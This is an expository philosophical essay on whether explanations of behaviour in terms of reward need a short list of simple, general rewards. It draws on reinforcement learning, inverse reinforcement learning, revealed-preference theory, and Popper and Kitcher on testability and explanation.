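# Whether reward explanations of behaviour need a small set of simple, general rewards

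## What the claim says and the argument for it

People often explain a behaviour by naming the reward the agent gets or expects from it. They might say that a woman took a job for the money, that a man tells a story for the laugh, or that a rat presses a lever for the food. These are *reward explanations*. Some people are suspicious of them because it is easy to think of a reward for almost any behaviour. One response, the *small-set demand*, is to accept reward explanations only if they draw on a few simple rewards, each of which applies to many kinds of behaviour. The reasoning is that without such a limit, "she did it for the reward" explains nothing.

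A woman tries a new food, likes it, and is soon eating it every week. Someone who has read a little psychology will call this reward learning, because the food tasted pleasant and the taste made her more likely to eat it again. That sounds right, but her story could easily have gone another way. She might have disliked the food, kept eating it now and then, and acquired the taste. She might have left it alone for a year and liked it on the second try. Or she might have loved it but rarely eaten it, or loved it, eaten it daily for a month and gone off it.

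If all of these count as reward learning too, the label fits any history a person can have with a food, and a listener can't learn from it which history this woman had. If only the original story counts, the label is inaccurate for people in general, because they do all of these things.

A defender of the label can accept that all the stories count. How the woman's eating changes may depend on whether the food contains a nutrient she lacks, her experience with similar foods, and how she expects other people to react when they see her eat it. Human behaviour varies widely, so a theory that covers all of it has to be flexible. The critic replies that atomic theory is also true and covers everything she does at the table, but nobody uses it to predict whether she will order the dish again.

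The defender's reply is better than it looks in one respect, because a theory that ties the woman's eating to a missing nutrient can be tested. A doctor could measure the deficiency before anyone sees what she eats, and what she eats could then contradict the theory. If the theory instead appeals to what she expects other people to think, a theorist can much more easily adjust the account of her expectations afterwards to fit what she ate.

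### The terms

A *reward* is an outcome, or a number attached to an outcome, that someone credits with making an agent learn, choose or repeat a behaviour. Both a plate of food and the score a theorist gives it can be rewards. A *reinforcer* is an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent or stronger, a regularity psychologists call the law of effect. This definition does not depend on what the agent feels.

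A *primary* reward, such as food, works without learning. A *secondary* reward works because the agent has learned to connect it with another reward. In *Basics of Human Reinforcement*, a blog essay on how far ideas from animal conditioning apply to people, Alexander (2011) gives money as the classic example. Banknotes have no natural appeal, but children learn early that they buy sweets and toys. Researchers have also trained monkeys to use currency.

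A simple learning rule shows how a reward could do its work:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

V is how good the agent expects the food to be, r is how good it turns out to be, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the agent learns. The difference r − V(old) is the *prediction error*, or how much better or worse the food was than expected. Suppose the woman starts with an expectation of 2, every plate is worth 8 to her, and α is one half. Her expectation rises to 5 after the first plate, then to 6.5, then to 7.25. If she tends to eat what she expects to enjoy, she will eat the dish more often.

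Now suppose that the first three plates are worth 1, 3 and 6. Her expectation falls to 1.5, then rises to 2.25 and about 4.1, which matches the story of an acquired taste. Both stories use the same rule and differ only in the rewards, which the person telling the story supplied. If he chose them after watching her eat, he was *retrofitting*, which means choosing rewards to fit behaviour already seen, so that the two are bound to agree.

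Three more terms come from the mathematics of choice. A *reward function* R assigns a number R(s, a) to each action a in each situation s. A *policy* π is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. A *planner* P is the procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, so that P(R) = π.

A toy example shows the difference between a reward function and a planner. A woman is either hungry or full, and she can either eat or decline food. Eating is worth 5 when she is hungry and −1 when she is full, and declining is always worth 0. A planner that picks the action with the higher number gives the policy "eat when hungry, decline when full". With the same rewards, a planner that picks the lower number gives the policy "decline when hungry, eat when full". An onlooker sees only what she does, so he has to guess both the reward function and the planner.

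Real planners also have to look ahead. Alexander points out that reinforcement learning uses *expected* reward, much as utility theory uses expected utility, and he concedes that many of the processes by which people compute it "remain vague". So a reward explanation can be loose both in its choice of reward and in its account of how the agent got from the reward to the act.

### Learning from a reward and aiming at one

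"She did it for the reward" can mean that a past reward caused her to learn the behaviour, or that she is now pursuing the reward as a goal. People often confuse these two claims.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner put pigeons in a box that delivered rewards regardless of what the birds did. If a reward happened to arrive while a pigeon was tilting its head, the pigeon went on tilting its head. Alexander, retelling the experiment, says the bird continued "in the hope of gaining more rewards". The behaviour he describes supports only the weaker claim that the reward caused the pigeon to learn to tilt its head more often. The claim that the pigeon hoped for more rewards is about what it was after, and needs separate evidence.

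Alexander counts a smoker who quits on his doctor's advice among the cases that conditioning does not obviously cover. The smoker enjoys smoking, it has not yet noticeably harmed him, and he stops because the doctor says it will cause cancer. His goal is to stay well, but he has never experienced quitting and then escaping cancer, so that outcome cannot have trained him. Alexander also notes that most patients ignore such advice, while people often do quit after their first heart attack, and he asks why, if he knows heroin is enjoyable, he cannot become addicted just by thinking about it. People seem to respond much more to consequences they have experienced than to those they have only heard described. Some people do respond to described consequences, though, and an account based only on past reinforcement has to explain why.

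A creature could learn all its habits through reward without wanting reward. For example, a father might want his daughter to do well at school, perhaps because a long run of small rewards shaped that wish. He still wants her to do well, and would probably turn down a pill that made him feel just as good while she failed.

The number of rewards may depend on whether "reward" means something that shaped a person's behaviour or something she is now trying to get. Four or five rewards could shape all of a person's behaviour over her life and still leave her with thousands of separate aims. Someone who asks for a small set of rewards should therefore say which meaning they intend.

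### How a list of rewards grows

The demand has some intuitive appeal because lists of rewards tend to get longer. Alexander's essay is a good example, partly because he is candid about what he is doing. He observes that most humans do things that seem unlikely to end in sugar water, asks whether this violates behaviourist principles, and answers that it doesn't. He counts food and sex as primary rewards and money as a secondary one. He then adds status, which he suggests may be a primary reward specific to social animals, and "moral, aesthetic, and value-based considerations", some of which the psychologist Albert Bandura called internal reinforcement. Finally, he says people may continue an activity solely because it makes them feel good about themselves.

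His support for these additions is uneven. For status, he offers the rush he feels at a compliment and, for readers who find that unscientific, studies in which monkeys give up sugary juice to look at pictures of high-status monkeys but demand extra juice to look at low-status ones. The monkey studies are respectable evidence because the amount of juice measures reward independently of the behaviour that the reward is supposed to explain. They show that monkeys value the sight of a high-ranking monkey, but not whether that value is primary or learned. For morality and beauty, he says only that evolutionary psychology explains why such rewards might exist.

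Once status counts as a reward, it can explain a great deal of behaviour. Alexander reports a study by Ostrov and Gentile which found that children who watched violent television were more physically aggressive, and that watching educational programmes was even more strongly associated with bullying, name-calling and deliberate ostracism. The researchers suggest that these programmes often show a child misbehaving and looking cool and strong, and being punished only at the end, so young viewers miss the connection and learn that bullies have status. This may well be true, but if the children had turned out kinder, one could have said that the punishment taught them. A reader commenting on Alexander's essay as Sniffnoy suggested that the children might simply not have watched to the end.

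Alexander does not think a longer list of rewards explains everything. He writes about a smoker who quits on advice that "positing internal reinforcement just moves the problem to another level". If an inner reward made the man quit, we still have to explain why quitting, which he had never tried, was rewarding.

The remark is about this one patient, not internal rewards in general. Alexander defends internal rewards a few paragraphs earlier. He argues that all reinforcement has to be at least a little internal, since some structure inside the animal must respond to eating food and not to eating rocks, and he regards a drive for self-esteem as no more mysterious than a drive for food. He never asks for a short list of rewards. His essay shows how the list grows when a new kind of behaviour turns up, and it includes one case where he sees that adding to the list would not help.

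### The argument in steps

The worry about reward explanations is common, but people seldom spell it out. The version here is a reconstruction, and few if any authors have put forward exactly these premises.

1. For any behaviour, there is some reward that would account for it.
2. If a scheme of explanation can account for any behaviour whatever, its explanations are meaningless unless something limits the rewards it may appeal to.
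3. Only a small set of simple, general rewards limits them enough.

Therefore, reward explanations are meaningful only if such a set exists.

The claim depends largely on the words *small*, *simple* and *general*. *Small* means few enough to list before looking at the behaviour. *Simple* means that one can describe each reward briefly, without building the behaviour into the description. "Food" meets this condition, but "the satisfaction of eating dumplings on a Tuesday" does not. *General* means that each reward accounts for many kinds of behaviour. Psychologists use the related term *trans-situational* for a reinforcer that strengthens many different behaviours in many settings.

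The word "exists" also needs care. Anyone can write down a short list of rewards, so the set must account for what people and animals do, or at least for the behaviours that reward explanations are supposed to cover.

The conclusion follows if "meaningful" has the same sense throughout. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that reward explanations need a limit on admissible rewards, and according to premise 3, only one kind of limit is strict enough. Premise 1 is close to mathematics, and one can try to prove it, while premise 2 belongs to the philosophy of explanation. Premise 3 contains the word "only", so one other sufficient constraint would refute it. An obvious candidate is the doctor's test for the missing nutrient, which identifies a reward by measuring something other than the behaviour.

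The conclusion is conditional, so people who accept all three premises can still disagree about whether to use reward explanations. Those who think a small set of simple, general rewards exists can keep using such explanations, but anyone who thinks human motives are too many and too varied will give them up.

The conclusion also makes a small set necessary but not sufficient. Even if status were the only reward on the list, an ingenious person could use it to explain almost any behaviour. They could say that one man wears an expensive suit to gain status, and that another wears an old jumper to gain the status of someone who doesn't need to bother with suits.

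### Three senses of "meaningful"

A reward explanation could fail to be meaningful in at least three ways, and someone who makes the argument may mean any of them.

A reward explanation could lack *content*. An explanation has content if it rules something out. "He quit to save money" rules out quite a lot, but "He quit because quitting was rewarding" rules out nothing if "rewarding" just means "what he went on to do".

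It could be *untestable*, meaning that nobody could gather evidence for or against it. A claim can have content and still be untestable. For example, the claim that Caesar crossed the Rubicon more for glory than for safety could be false, but perhaps no surviving evidence will ever settle it.

A discussion among readers of Alexander's essay shows how an explanation can be testable in some cases but not others. A commenter called pjeby proposed that smokers quit when they vividly picture the harm, and drew two testable predictions from this. Smokers who know someone who got lung cancer from smoking should quit more often, and so should people told to imagine their own diseased bodies whenever they want a cigarette. Another commenter, Vladimir_M, had pointed out that the threat of a modest fine keeps smokers from lighting up for long periods, before they have paid any fine, while a doctor's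 warnings about cancer mostly fail. According to pjeby, the pain of a fine is very easy to imagine. That may be true, but neither commenter had a measure of how vividly smokers imagine fines. Without one, a defender can rate vividness high wherever a threat works and low wherever it does not.

A statement could also have content and pass its tests without explaining the behaviour. "She eats dumplings every Tuesday" is easy to check, but it doesn't explain why she eats dumplings rather than soup. An explanation in this sense identifies what made the agent do this thing when she might have done another.

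How strong the conclusion is depends on what "meaningful" means. If it means having content, then without a small set of rewards, "she did it for the money" would not even be a claim that could be false. If it means testable, the sentence may still be true, but we would have no way to find out. If it means explanatory, someone could accept that the sentence is true and well supported, and object only that it leaves the behaviour as puzzling as before. The meaning of the premises changes too, so a reason for accepting premise 2 in one sense may not be a reason for accepting it in another.

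## Why a reward can be fitted to any behaviour

The argument's first premise is that every behaviour has some reward that would account for it. This is close to a theorem. If an agent always does the same thing in a given situation, a simple recipe produces a reward that its behaviour maximises. The few cases where the recipe fails show which conditions it depends on.

### Five evenings

Over five evenings a person drinks tea, coffee, tea, coffee and tea. We can treat each evening as a separate situation and give a reward of 1 to the drink she took that evening and 0 to the other. Her sequence then scores 5, the highest possible total. Every other sequence scores less, because it loses a point for each evening on which it differs from hers. For example, tea, tea, tea, coffee, tea scores 4.

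Choosing between two drinks on each of five evenings allows 2⁵ = 32 sequences. If she had chosen any of the other 31, the same recipe would have produced a reward under which that sequence was best. A theorist who intends to use the recipe can therefore say before the first evening that she will maximise her reward, and he can't be wrong.

The theorist's reward has numbers for only five evenings, so it doesn't predict what she will drink on the sixth. He can add a 1 for tea or a 1 for coffee, and the reward will still fit everything she has done so far. He may expect coffee, but that expectation comes from a different reward, one for having a change from the night before. Perhaps she drinks coffee when she has work to finish, and had work on the second and fourth evenings. A reward for staying awake to work would then fit the same five evenings, but would predict tea on the sixth if she had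 the evening free. Unlike the recipe, both of these rewards commit the theorist to a prediction about the sixth evening.

The recipe works for any deterministic policy π, meaning one that picks a single action π(s) in each situation s. Set

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent acts indefinitely and discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now. Following π earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The reward at any step is at most 1, so no other behaviour earns a higher total. An agent that departs from π loses a point at that step and can't make it up later. The proof doesn't depend on how actions change the agent's situation, so the result holds in every environment.

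An even easier choice is to give every action in every situation a reward of 0. All behaviour, including what this person did, is then optimal, because nothing earns more than anything else. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any constant reward has the same effect, and that no number of further observations can rule it out.

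Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour regard the zero reward as a nuisance. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, use "degeneracy" to describe the problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They suggest picking a reward that separates the observed policy from worse ones as sharply as possible. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) similarly maximises the gap in reward between an expert's policy and one known to be worse. These methods rule out the zero reward, but they don't prevent retrofitting, because the five-evening recipe also separates what the person did from everything else she might have done.

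### All the rewards that fit

Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell began by describing the complete set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In the version that Amin and Singh restate, rewards attach to situations and not to actions, and π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

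R is a column of numbers, one reward for each situation. Pa is a table in which row s gives the probability of moving from s to each situation if the agent does a. Pπ is the same kind of table for an agent that follows π. I is the identity matrix, γ is the discount factor, and the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. The sign ≥ 0 means that every entry of the resulting column is at least zero.

In the formula, the product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R equals R + γPπR + γ²Pπ²R + …. This is a column, V, of the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows π from then on. The condition is then PπV ≥ PaV, which means that wherever the agent is, following π takes it somewhere at least as good, on average, as doing a would.

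In the drinks example, suppose there are only two situations, "having tea" and "having coffee", with rewards R(tea) and R(coffee). The person can always choose either drink next, and γ is 1/2. If she always chooses tea, then V(tea) = 2R(tea) and V(coffee) = R(coffee) + R(tea). The condition requires V(tea) ≥ V(coffee), which simplifies to R(tea) ≥ R(coffee). So, as expected, always choosing tea fits anyone who likes tea at least as much as coffee.

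Now suppose she alternates. After tea she moves to coffee, so V(coffee) must be at least V(tea). After coffee she moves to tea, so V(tea) must be at least V(coffee). The two values must be equal, and since V(coffee) − V(tea) is two thirds of R(coffee) − R(tea), the two rewards must be equal too. So a reward that depends only on the drink fits this pattern only if she doesn't care what she drinks. The recipe fitted it easily because it could reward coffee specifically on the second evening.

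If rewards may attach to actions too, the fitting set is much larger. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an explicit formula for it:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′) + A(s, a).

Here p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all situations s′. A(s, a) is 0 for actions the agent takes, and can be 0 or any negative number for actions it doesn't take. V can assign any number to each situation. Every choice of V and A gives a reward that fits, and no other rewards fit. Setting V and A to 0 everywhere gives the zero reward. Setting V to 1/(1 − γ) everywhere, and A to −1 for every action not taken, gives the five-evening recipe. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a similar result for a fixed number of steps, as in the five-evening example.

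Some of this freedom is harmless. Amin and Singh note that the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every environment, and that choosing between them is like choosing between dollars and cents. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes the choice of scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. This rules out the zero reward, but it still allows a reward spread evenly over all situations and actions, which also makes every behaviour optimal.

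The more serious problem is that substantially different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in the environment where the agent is observed. Watching the agent longer in that environment doesn't help. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch repeated Russell's 1998 point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, though watching the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities.

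### Random behaviour and behaviour that depends on the past

The recipe assumed that the agent does one definite thing in each situation. Suppose a person instead tosses a coin each evening to decide between tea and coffee. If either drink were worth even slightly more to her, she would do better by always choosing it, so tossing a coin is optimal only if the two are worth exactly the same. The formula for the fitting rewards enforces this equality by requiring A to be 0 for every action the agent sometimes takes.

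A reward can be fitted to random behaviour, but only one that makes the agent indifferent between its options, and such a reward explains very little. Someone who drinks tea on 70 per cent of evenings, at random, must be indifferent between tea and the alternative, and so must someone who drinks it on 10 per cent. The same reward fits both people, so it can't explain why their habits differ.

A theorist who dislikes this result can change the planner. Suppose the agent maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, where λ is positive and entropy measures how unpredictable the choices are. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives a formula for this planner as well, with λ log π(a|s) in place of A, where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent does a in s. If neither drink affects what happens later, the 70 per cent tea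 drinker must value tea above coffee by λ × log(0.7/0.3), which is about 0.85 if λ is 1 and about 1.7 if λ is 2. The percentages now carry information about the reward, but the size of the difference depends on the theorist's choice of λ. Under this planner, no finite reward can explain a person who never drinks coffee, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Behaviour that depends on the past raises a different problem. Suppose someone alternates between tea and coffee each evening. If the only situation is "evening", she does different things in the same situation, so no deterministic policy describes her. Including yesterday's drink in the situation solves this. She then does one definite thing in "evening after tea" and another in "evening after coffee", and the recipe works again.

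If her choice depends on the last two drinks, the theorist can include both in his description of her situation. At the extreme, he can include everything that has ever happened to her. Every deterministic way of behaving, however elaborate its rule, is then a policy, so some reward fits it. But no situation would come up twice, so a reward for what she did in one situation would give us no way to predict what she will do in the next.

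### A shopper whom no utility function fits

Economists have long asked whether a person's choices could be maximising something, which they usually call utility rather than reward. They usually say beforehand what the utility may depend on, which makes it possible for a fit to fail.

On Monday apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys two pears. On Tuesday apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys two apples. She spends 4 each day, when she could have bought the other day's basket for 2.

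Suppose her utility depends only on how many apples and pears she gets, and that more fruit is always better. On Monday she could have had two apples and a pear for 2 + 2 = 4, but she chose two pears. So two pears must be at least as good as two apples and a pear, and therefore better than two apples. On Tuesday she could have had two pears and an apple for 2 + 2 = 4, but she chose two apples. By the same reasoning, two apples are better than two pears. These conclusions contradict each other, so no utility function of this kind fits her shopping.

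Her purchases violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. A basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. The weak axiom says that if A is revealed preferred to B, then B must not be strictly revealed preferred to A. The generalised axiom extends this to longer chains, so if A is revealed preferred to B, B to C and so on down to Z, then Z must not be strictly revealed preferred to A. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), explains that the two axioms are equivalent when there are only two goods.

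It is obvious that someone with a consistent liking for more will obey the generalised axiom. Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. By Afriat's theorem, whenever a finite list of purchases and prices obeys the axiom, some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. ("Concave" means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) The theorem also comes with a practical test. The purchases fit if and only if one can find a number u for each day and a positive number λ for each day such that, for every pair of days s and t,

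u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of day s's basket at day t's prices − amount spent on day t).

One can think of u as the utility of the day's basket and λ as the value of a little extra money that day. For the shopper, the test requires

u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 2λ(Monday)

u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday).

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −2λ(Monday) − 2λ(Tuesday), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

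If the numbers exist, the proof of the theorem uses them and the purchases to construct a utility function. This is also retrofitting, since the function is constructed after the purchases are made, but here the economist has accepted limits that some patterns of purchases would violate.

If more fruit need not be better, a constant utility function fits any purchases, as Dziewulski and colleagues observe, much as the zero reward fits any behaviour. Purchases that break the axiom can also be fitted when goods come only in whole units. Suppose a person buys one unit of the first good at prices 3 and 2, and one unit of the second at prices 2 and 3. This breaks the axiom, but a utility function that counts units still fits, because the money saved by choosing the cheaper good would not have bought another unit. This does not happen with the apples and pears, since the extra pear on Monday and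 the extra apple on Tuesday were whole pieces of fruit.

The more an economist assumes beforehand, the more easily observations can contradict him. Another of the survey's examples, retold here with betting tickets, involves a fair coin toss. A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 1. Someone spends 2 on a single heads ticket. One purchase can't form a cycle, so Afriat's theorem guarantees a utility function that fits. But the same money would have bought two tails tickets, which pay twice as much with the same probability. If the economist had also assumed that a plainly better gamble must have higher utility, this one purchase would have proved him wrong.

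The limits are also easy to drop. A reward can explain the shopper's choices if price itself can be rewarding. Suppose each unit of the day's more expensive fruit is worth 3 to her, and each unit of the cheaper fruit is worth 1. With 4 to spend on Monday, two pears are worth 6, four apples are worth 4, and one pear with two apples is worth 5, so she buys two pears. On Tuesday the same calculation leads her to buy two apples. Economists study people like this, and the survey covers a model in which spending enters the utility function directly.

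This new reward can still be tested. If the price of a pear rises to 4 while apples stay at 1, she can buy one pear worth 3 or four apples worth 4, so she should buy apples. If she buys the pear anyway, the theorist can raise the value of the dearer fruit from 3 to 5, and the reward will fit all her choices again.

### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

The shopper's case depends on limiting what counts as valuable. A reward can fail in a different way when it has to reproduce more than what one person actually did. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a reward that will get a learning agent, Bob, to do a task she has in mind. They consider only *Markov* rewards, which can depend on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows, but not on anything earlier.

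Alice's task might be a set of acceptable policies. The reward must then make all of these optimal and every other policy worse. Suppose she wants Bob to serve one tea and one coffee over two evenings, in either order, and Bob's situation is only "first evening" or "second evening". If tea earned more than coffee on the first evening, serving coffee first and tea second would not be optimal, because Bob could do better by changing the first drink. Similarly, if coffee earned more, serving tea first would not be optimal. The two drinks must therefore earn the same on the first evening, and by the same argument on the second. But then serving tea twice is as good as serving one of each, so no reward can rule it out.

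Abel and colleagues give an example with this structure, and another in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They prove that such failures exist for sets of acceptable policies, for rankings of policies, and for rankings of the paths an agent might take. For some tasks, no reward works even if Alice can choose the discount factor or how actions change the situation. She can use a linear program to find out in reasonable time whether a suitable reward exists and, if it does, to produce one.

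To see how common the problem is, the researchers drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four situations and three actions, and tested 200 sets at each setting. At nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may depend on the environments they picked. Rewards can express more tasks if the acceptable policies must beat the rest but need not tie with one another. For example, no reward can express "anything but two coffees" if ties are required, but if they aren't, Alice can reward tea slightly more than coffee on both evenings.

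None of this refutes the first premise if "behaviour" means what an agent actually did. The recipe gives a reward for any single deterministic policy. The one exception that Abel and colleagues report for a single policy concerns what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches, which nobody will observe. Their result matters if a reward explanation is also supposed to cover what the person would have been equally happy to do. For example, no Markov reward on those two situations can capture the ordinary goal of someone who wanted one tea and one coffee, in either order.

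Adding memory solves Alice's problem, because if the situation on the second evening includes the first drink, she can give a reward of 1 for serving the other one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) generalises this. It starts from preferences over whole histories, or probability distributions over them, and assumes the four standard axioms of rational preference. These require that the agent can compare any two options, that its preferences don't run in circles, that mixing both options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged, and that some mixture of the best and worst of three options is as good as the middle one. A utility function u over histories then exists, and the reward for each new event can be the amount by which that event raises u.

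This reward depends on the entire past, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. They need a fifth axiom to get a Markov reward. Roughly, it requires that putting the same event in front of two histories scales the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event. A person who enjoys coffee only if she had tea yesterday will violate this axiom if her observations record only the current drink. Putting tea first reverses her preference between coffee and some mildly pleasant alternative, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do.

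### What the theorist is free to adjust

The recipe relies on finely described situations. A reward could fit the choices on all five evenings because "the second evening" counted as a separate situation. When the only situations were tea and coffee, a reward could fit those choices only by valuing the two drinks equally. A short list of simple, general rewards would remove much of the freedom to make such fine distinctions, since it would not include "coffee on the second evening".

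A theorist can also adjust what the agent believes. Suppose his list contains only one reward, with tea worth 1 and coffee worth 0. The person drank coffee on the second and fourth evenings, and he explains that she thought the tea had run out on those evenings. By assigning a suitable belief to each evening, he can fit any of the 32 sequences without changing the reward. He can explain the shopper's choices in the same way, since she may care only about how good the fruit is and believe that more expensive fruit is fresher.

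That leaves the planner, which includes how patient the agent is. Suppose a student can study tonight and pass an exam tomorrow, which is worth 10 to her, or watch television tonight, which is worth 3. If her discount rate γ is 0.9, studying is worth 9 to her now, so she studies. A student with no concern for tomorrow will also study if studying itself is worth 9 to her tonight. More generally, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that a suitable change of reward will keep exactly the same policies optimal at any other discount rate between 0 and 1, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this to agents that look no further than the next step. So the student's choice alone doesn't show whether she is far-sighted or just likes studying.

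If the planner doesn't have to be rational, the theorist can also keep the reward for tea at 1 and for coffee at 0, give the person correct beliefs, and say that she picks the better drink on some evenings and the worse one on others. This again fits all 32 sequences with a single, simple reward. So a theorist who accepts a short list of rewards can still retrofit them to behaviour, unless something also fixes what the agent believes and how it chooses.

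## When an account that fits everything tells us nothing

In *Science*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 1953, the philosopher Karl Popper (1962) described one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. He observed that the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler could explain both men equally easily. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, which means turning an impulse to some higher purpose. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

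A reward theorist has it even easier, since he can say that the first man found killing rewarding and the second found rescuing rewarding.

In 1919 Popper told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory, and Adler explained it at once, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold. He meant that Adler could interpret any case to fit the theory, so a long run of fitting cases was no evidence for it.

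Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would look slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and finding no shift would have shown the theory to be wrong. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

### Three readings of the premise

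The argument's second premise is that if a scheme can account for any behaviour, its explanations are meaningless unless something limits the rewards it may appeal to. This goes further than Popper, who is an obvious ally. He wrote that a theory which fails his test is not thereby "meaningless", and that he was trying to separate science from everything else, not to decide what has meaning or what is true. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology.

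If "meaningless" means having no content, the premise is false, because a scheme that can explain any behaviour can still produce explanations that have content. English can describe any behaviour, but English sentences are not empty. Similarly, "he drowned the child for the insurance money" is false if he knew that the child wasn't insured, even though a reward theorist could have explained any other act. A shorter list of rewards wouldn't give content to the explanations that are empty, since a theorist can stretch even "status" to cover almost anything.

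The premise is more plausible if "meaningless" means untestable. No observation of behaviour alone could count against the bare claim that people do what they find rewarding. But we can test the claim about the insurance money by finding out whether there was a policy, whether the man knew about it and whether he had debts. Popper thought a real test requires people to agree beforehand which observations would refute the theory. Without that agreement, a theorist who learns that there was no policy can say that the man believed there was one, or that he wanted to be notorious. Popper called this kind of rescue a "conventionalist twist". He thought it was always possible, but that it lowered the theory's scientific status each time.

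In the remaining sense, a statement is meaningless if it doesn't explain anything. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1989) repeats a stock example in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*. If someone asks why a piece of copper expanded when it was heated, the answer "all copper expands when heated" is true and well tested, but it hardly helps. "People do what they find rewarding" may be true and unhelpful in the same way. Whether it is depends on what an explanation has to do, and philosophers disagree about that.

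### Fitting old facts and predicting new ones

The theorist watched a woman drink tea and coffee for five evenings and then chose rewards to match. Philosophers of science call this *accommodation*. If he had named the rewards before watching her, he would have been making a *prediction*. Most people trust predictions more, but it isn't obvious why they should, since the rewards and the woman's behaviour are the same in both cases.

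Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that early writers commonly separated prediction from retrofitting by time, so that a prediction had to come before the observation. Another test is whether the theorist used the observation to build the theory. Suppose the woman kept a diary of what she drank last year, and the theorist has never read it. If he works out her rewards from this week's drinks and then checks them against the diary, he is predicting by the second test, even though she had the drinks in the diary long ago. The second test seems better for reward explanations, because retrofitting depends on what the theorist used.

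People's reactions to cheating suggest that the difference between prediction and accommodation matters. *State of the field: Why novel prediction matters* discusses a scientist who pretends to have predicted a result that she had only accommodated. She seems dishonest, and her dishonesty seems to undermine her results. A natural explanation is that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. That explanation makes sense only if accommodation supports a theory less than prediction does.

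In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, the philosophers Hitchcock and Sober think the trouble with accommodation is *overfitting*, or fitting a theory to accidents in the data. Suppose a woman drinks tea on four evenings in five and coffee on the rest, by chance. One week she has coffee on Wednesday and Sunday. A theorist who fits a separate reward to each day will say that she values coffee more on Wednesdays and Sundays, and he will be right about all seven evenings, while someone who says only that she prefers tea will be right about five.

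In later weeks, the theory that she prefers tea will be right 80 per cent of the time. The day-by-day theory will be right 80 per cent of the time on the five days when it predicts tea, but only 20 per cent of the time on Wednesdays and Sundays, which averages about 63 per cent. So the theory that fitted the first week perfectly predicts later weeks less accurately.

This gives some support to the demand for a small set of rewards. Norton writes in *Model Selection* that the danger of overfitting is greater when the theorist chooses from a larger space of hypotheses. The day-by-day theorist had 2⁷ = 128 patterns to choose from, while someone who considers only "always tea" and "always coffee" has two. Someone free to invent any reward has the largest space of all, so the good fit of his account is the least reliable.

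But Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective *only* when the method used fails to guard against overfitting, and there are ways of guarding against it that don't shorten the list of rewards. The theorist could fit his rewards to half of the woman's evenings and check them on the other half. If they do well on evenings he hadn't used, it hardly matters that he had a thousand rewards to choose from. (If he tries all thousand on the second half and reports the best, he has started overfitting again.)

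Splitting the data works only when there is enough behaviour to split. Popper's rescuer acted once and died, so a theorist would have to test the explanation on something else, such as how the man had treated strangers before.

### Few patterns, many conclusions

Kitcher's account of explanation comes closer than Popper's to requiring a small set of rewards. He thinks we understand the world better when we can derive many facts by reusing the same patterns of argument. On his view, an explanation is a derivation that belongs to the best overall system of such derivations, so we can't judge it by looking at it alone.

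Applied to rewards, a pattern might look like this:

1. A can do X or one of several other things.
2. X will bring A more R than any of the others would.
3. A does whatever will bring A the most R.
4. So A does X.

The letters are blanks, and Kitcher requires a pattern to come with *filling instructions* for what may go in each blank. Here A could be any person or animal, X any action, and R might have to be food, money or status. The pattern also includes a classification, which marks lines 1 to 3 as premises and line 4 as following from them.

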